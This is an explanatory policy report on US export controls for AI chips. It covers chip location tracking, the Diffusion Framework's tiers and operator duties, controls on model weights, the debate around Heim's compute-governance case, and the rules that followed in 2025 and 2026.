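In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

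This is weak evidence by itself. Foster supports the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Both statements could also be true, because Nvidia might be able to build a tracking system while the industry doubted that it would be reliable enough to meet a legal requirement.

Nvidia's own conduct is stronger evidence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. At least for periodic checks on cooperative customers, tracking now looks more feasible than Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location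 of AI Chips Is a Mirage* suggested in 2025, when it argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale.

The announcement also fits the workshop's suggestion that HEMs could serve as conditions on international sales, although here the seller imposed the condition. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what will happen to operators that refuse. It also reports Nvidia as saying that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, both newer than the H100. CSET recommended an independent system, whereas this tool is run by the company that sells the chips.

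Congress may soon settle whether location checks become law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a move was under way by July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Politico reporting cited in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the deadlines and the choice of methods could still change.

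Foster intends to propose a stricter requirement in the new year. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. This would be close to offline licensing and much broader than location verification.

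## What the Diffusion Framework asked of data-centre operators

The Diffusion Framework put most of its conditions on the companies that run AI chips. In the opening of a RAND paper, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Heim lists three aims for the rule: keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, managing security risks, and letting useful technology spread. These aims conflict in practice. Harithas (2025) notes in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that American companies have to expand overseas, but every new data centre there is another possible route for chip diversion.

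### Three tiers and the routes into tier 2

BIS required licences worldwide and then made exceptions. Heim described three groups of countries in an interview for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could get chips almost freely. Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, where BIS would deny licences by default. All other countries were in tier 2. As under the 2023 controls, a company's treatment depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located.

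Most of the framework's complexity concerned tier 2. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule's text, sets out four ways chips could go there. For two of them, BIS had to approve the operator in advance as a validated end user (VEU).

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Buyers not based in tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
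| Ordinary licence | Buyers not based in tier 3 | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National VEU | Companies not based in tier 3, with separate approval for each country | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | Companies based in tier 1 | 25 per cent of the company's computing power in tier 2 as a whole, and 7 per cent in any one country | Depends on the company's size |

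Heim's figures of 1,700 and 50,000 match the text, but he was slightly wrong to say that small orders had a presumption of approval, which would still mean applying for a licence. Under the Framework, the exporter instead needed a signed certification from the buyer, a copy of which went to BIS, and had to give advance notice of shipments of about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get around it by setting up subsidiaries.

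The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply the country cap on a first-come, first-served basis, presuming approval until licensed exports reached the cap and then refusing further applications. A country could up to double its cap by giving assurances to the US government. Chips for validated end users (VEUs) did not count towards the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

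The small-order exception kept buyers well away from the largest training runs of the time, but the country cap did not. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four and a half years on the 1,700 H100s allowed under the exception, and about 58 days on the 50,000 allowed under the cap.

### How much an approved operator could build

Universal status let a company deploy across tier 2 under one approval, as long as it kept most of its computing power in tier 1. For example, a US operator with 1,000,000 H100 equivalents worldwide had to keep at least 750,000 in tier 1, including at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place the other 250,000 in tier 2, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so using the full allowance required at least four countries.

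These limits rise with the company's worldwide total. To go from 70,000 to 77,000 in Saudi Arabia, the operator would need a worldwide total of 1,100,000, which means adding 93,000 in other countries.

Heim described universal status as the simplest way to deploy around the world, and for the largest cloud companies it probably was. But a tier 1 company with 100,000 H100 equivalents could place only 7,000 of them, or 7%, in any one tier 2 country. BIS also let tier 1 companies apply for national status, under which they could start with 40,000 per country. At those limits, a company needed about 570,000 H100 equivalents before universal status allowed it more in a single country than national status did. By 2027 it would have needed about 4.6 million. However, BIS could impose extra conditions on national status and might seek assurances from the host government first.

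### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for recipients based outside tier 1. Tier 1 companies could keep these weights in tier 2 data centres that met the rule's security requirements.

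The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model. If someone published a model equivalent to one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the weight controls less burdensome than leaked drafts had suggested.

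Heim explained that the rule controlled model weights because someone who steals them no longer needs the chips that trained the model. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a discussion held two days after the rule's release, he said it left a gap because export controls do not apply to chips or weights that stay in the United States, where companies train and run most of these models. He wanted similar security requirements there too.

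### The operator's duties

A supplement to the rule set out what VEUs had to do. The main duties were to:

- report to BIS twice a year on how many controlled chips they had, of what types and at which facilities, including chips they had lost, scrapped or resold;
- keep records for five years and allow BIS to inspect both records and facilities;
- arrange secure shipment, check the inventory on arrival and report thefts within 30 days;
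- meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside assessor certifying this every year;
- keep windows out of the main server areas, maintain guard patrols or intrusion alarms at all hours, and vet staff who could enter unescorted;
- store controlled model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them;
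- avoid ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts, and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.

Heim mentioned checks based on reply times as one way for validated end users (VEUs) to show that their chips had not been moved. Under the framework's text, only applicants for national VEU status were asked to explain how they would verify this, with reply times given as an example. An American cloud company with universal VEU status had to count its chips but had no explicit duty to time their replies.

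If an outsider could extract a model's weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, which someone could extract in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary internet connection is much faster, so most connections to such a model would have needed this restriction.

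BIS could withdraw VEU status from an operator that broke the conditions. Most duties were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and the detailed requirements for data-centre security, AI security and staff vetting in January 2026.

### Heim's case for governing computing power

Heim argued on ChinaTalk that the rule would move "the unit of governance" from chips to computing power. Even if no chips entered China, Chinese users could still rent them abroad. An approved operator, however, has a continuing relationship with BIS and can check its customers, as cloud companies already do.

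Heim had already made part of this case in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argued that companies supplying computing power should have legal obligations to help secure and regulate AI. In the 2025 interviews, he added a foreign-policy argument. A country that rents from Microsoft gets computing power on demand, but that access can be cut off. Heim compared this to the international banking system and called it "weaponized interdependence". He acknowledged that it was a disadvantage for the countries concerned.

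The argument depends on operators having to check their customers, and his remarks on this point are mixed. Discussing Chinese companies that rent chips in places such as Malaysia, he told ChinaTalk, "This rule doesn't cover this issue." Later in the interview, he cited customer checks as a reason the rule provided better governance. He told Frazier that the rule governed remote access "only a tiny bit".

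### How far the rule reached remote rental

The main restriction on renting out chips was that a VEU needed BIS authorisation to rent them to a customer based outside tier 1 for training a model above the weights threshold. Companies that received chips under the tier 1 exception had to certify that they would follow the same restriction. Fine-tuning an existing model was allowed if it took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. Renting chips for inference was also allowed, and BIS committed not to prohibit it abroad unless equivalent restrictions applied in the United States.

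BIS gave cloud providers in general, including those in the United States, a milder instruction. If a customer from outside tier 1 wanted help training a model above the threshold, the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

VEUs also had to make sure that nobody used their chips, even for inference, on behalf of Chinese military or intelligence bodies or for repression. National VEUs had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year. Universal VEUs did not, although Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who appeared with Heim on ChinaTalk, named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other clouds.

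In the earlier example, a company legally buys a thousand H100s and rents them through an intermediary to a developer in China. The rule would not have restricted this arrangement unless the developer fell under another prohibition, for example because of military ties. A thousand H100s would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so the developer's model would be far below the threshold. The purchase would fit within the small-order exception, and the certification for that exception contained nothing about rental.

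So Heim's case for governing computing power supports this kind of rule better than it describes this particular one. The Framework gave BIS a relationship with large operators that it could later have used to demand more customer checks.

### Objections and replies

Oracle objected to the burden on operators. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, argued that FedRAMP High exists to protect government data and that thousands of commercial data centres do not meet it and have no reason to. He thought universal status would tie operators to BIS permanently and change the economics of building data centres. He was writing about a draft with 20 favoured countries and 60 days to comply, whereas the published rule had 18 and allowed at least 120 days. The published rule kept the FedRAMP High requirement, so that objection still applied. Oracle (2025) also criticised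 the published rule, asking what Switzerland and Poland had done to be dropped from the list of favoured countries.

Heim replied that universal status would mean fewer licences. Microsoft had previously needed one for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and now would need only a single approval. He also thought the large providers already met most of the security requirements, and noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident the company could comply fully. He conceded that newer and smaller providers would find it harder to comply.

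Both sides seem partly right. A cloud company may have FedRAMP High certification for the data centres that serve the US government and still face expensive work at its other data centres. Universal status did reduce the need for licences in the Gulf, where BIS already required them. Countries such as Switzerland and Poland had not needed licences for these chips before the Framework, so universal status there reduced paperwork that the Framework itself had created.

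*Silent Saboteurs*, from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), says that the ratios and caps "defy market logic in some cases" and could become obsolete as AI changes. It also criticises the rule for dividing the European Union's internal market between tiers.

Heim answered that the ratios matched where computing power already was. He was sure that more than 75 per cent of AI computing power was in tier 1 and more than half in the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment agreed that the United States had the majority. This makes the ratios less disruptive at first, but they applied to each company separately, so a worldwide average does not show that every operator could meet them. They would also matter more if cheap power or government money later drew data centres to the Gulf.

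Obsolescence is a bigger problem for the fixed limits than for the ratios, which grow with the industry. A country cap of 790 million TPP covers only half as many chips once each chip is twice as fast. The 10^26 threshold has a similar problem, because better algorithms can produce the same capability with fewer operations. RAND's later *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) supports this concern with an economic model in which falling costs give more actors an incentive to acquire an AI capability, until a government may be unable to sustain enforcement. Heim accepted that the limits would need regular revision. He also thought tier 1 was too rigid, because the rule gave other countries no clear way to join.

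Harithas worried that tier 2 countries might respond by pursuing a "Third Way", jointly building a mid-tier set of AI technologies that would not rival America's but would give them enough independence. Other critics expected China to supply whatever the United States withheld.

Heim replied that China had little to sell. He estimated that Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's and thought Huawei's software was worse too. In a database of several hundred AI models, about 250 of which had known hardware, he found two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. He and a colleague had also looked for data centres outside China that used Chinese chips and found few.

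This is reasonable evidence about supply in January 2025, but it does not fully answer Harithas, because countries that wanted a modest independent system could have bought Nvidia's H20, which the Framework did not control. Janet Egan of CNAS gave a better reply when she appeared with Heim on Frazier's podcast. She doubted that countries would pay for independence, since the United States and its partners had spent eight or nine years discussing how to reduce their reliance on Chinese minerals without achieving much.

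Heim warned that Chinese supply had to be monitored. He told ChinaTalk that the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that, because there was no problem now, there would be none later. He wanted someone to check again after six months and then every year. The need for these checks became clearer by late February, when Goujon and colleagues cited press reports that the factory making Huawei's Ascend chips had raised its share of usable chips from 20 to 40 per cent, which would double output from the same number of silicon wafers.

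### Abandonment in 2025

In May 2025, shortly before most of the duties were due to take effect, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, so operators never had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

The formal rescission seems to have been slower. The official record of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) links it to an agenda item called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". But parts of the Framework's text stayed in the regulations, including the requirement to send BIS a purchase order with a licence application, which was still there in August 2026.

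### What returned in January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought back some operator duties when it opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter collects information from the Chinese operator and certifies it to BIS. The table compares this with what the Framework required of VEUs.

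| Matter | Diffusion Framework | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Reports twice a year | No regular reports from operators |
| Location | National VEU applicants explain how they would check | No location checks |
| Customers | National VEUs list current customers | Exporter lists intended remote users from China and seven other places, and describes the operator's customer checks |
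| Remote rental | Limits on training models above 10^26 operations, and on military and other prohibited uses | No access for military, weapons-related or blacklisted users, whatever the size of the model |
| Model weights | Detailed security for closed models above the threshold | No transfer of weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS authorisation |
| Physical security | Detailed standards; yearly outside certification | A description of the operator's measures |

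The newer rule is broader on remote access, because it covers inference and small models and requires customer checks before BIS approves a sale. It is weaker after approval, because BIS intends to confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which will be difficult with operators in China. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Maxwell Roberts of IAPS argued that BIS would struggle to verify how Chinese buyers used the chips.

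The permitted quantities could also be large. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may reach half the amount shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could seek licences for up to 200,000. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 200,000 would be four times the Framework's basic cap for a tier 2 country. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese firm may now find it easier to get an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

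### Later policy for other countries

For other countries, the government has moved towards individual deals. In November 2025, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department let two companies based in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The UAE had accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment. Officials had negotiated such conditions in private before the Framework, and Heim had seen the Framework's publication of them in advance as an advantage.

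The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have returned to general rules based on the size of an order. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption, and larger orders would have needed prior government approval. If a single company wanted more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the company would have had to invest in American AI.

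Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of US companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models and security for foreign buyers. Fudan University interprets this as an attempt to influence computing abroad by working through selected American suppliers rather than reviewing every project. This approach would keep the Framework's preference for trusted American operators but drop its published limits on how much they could build.
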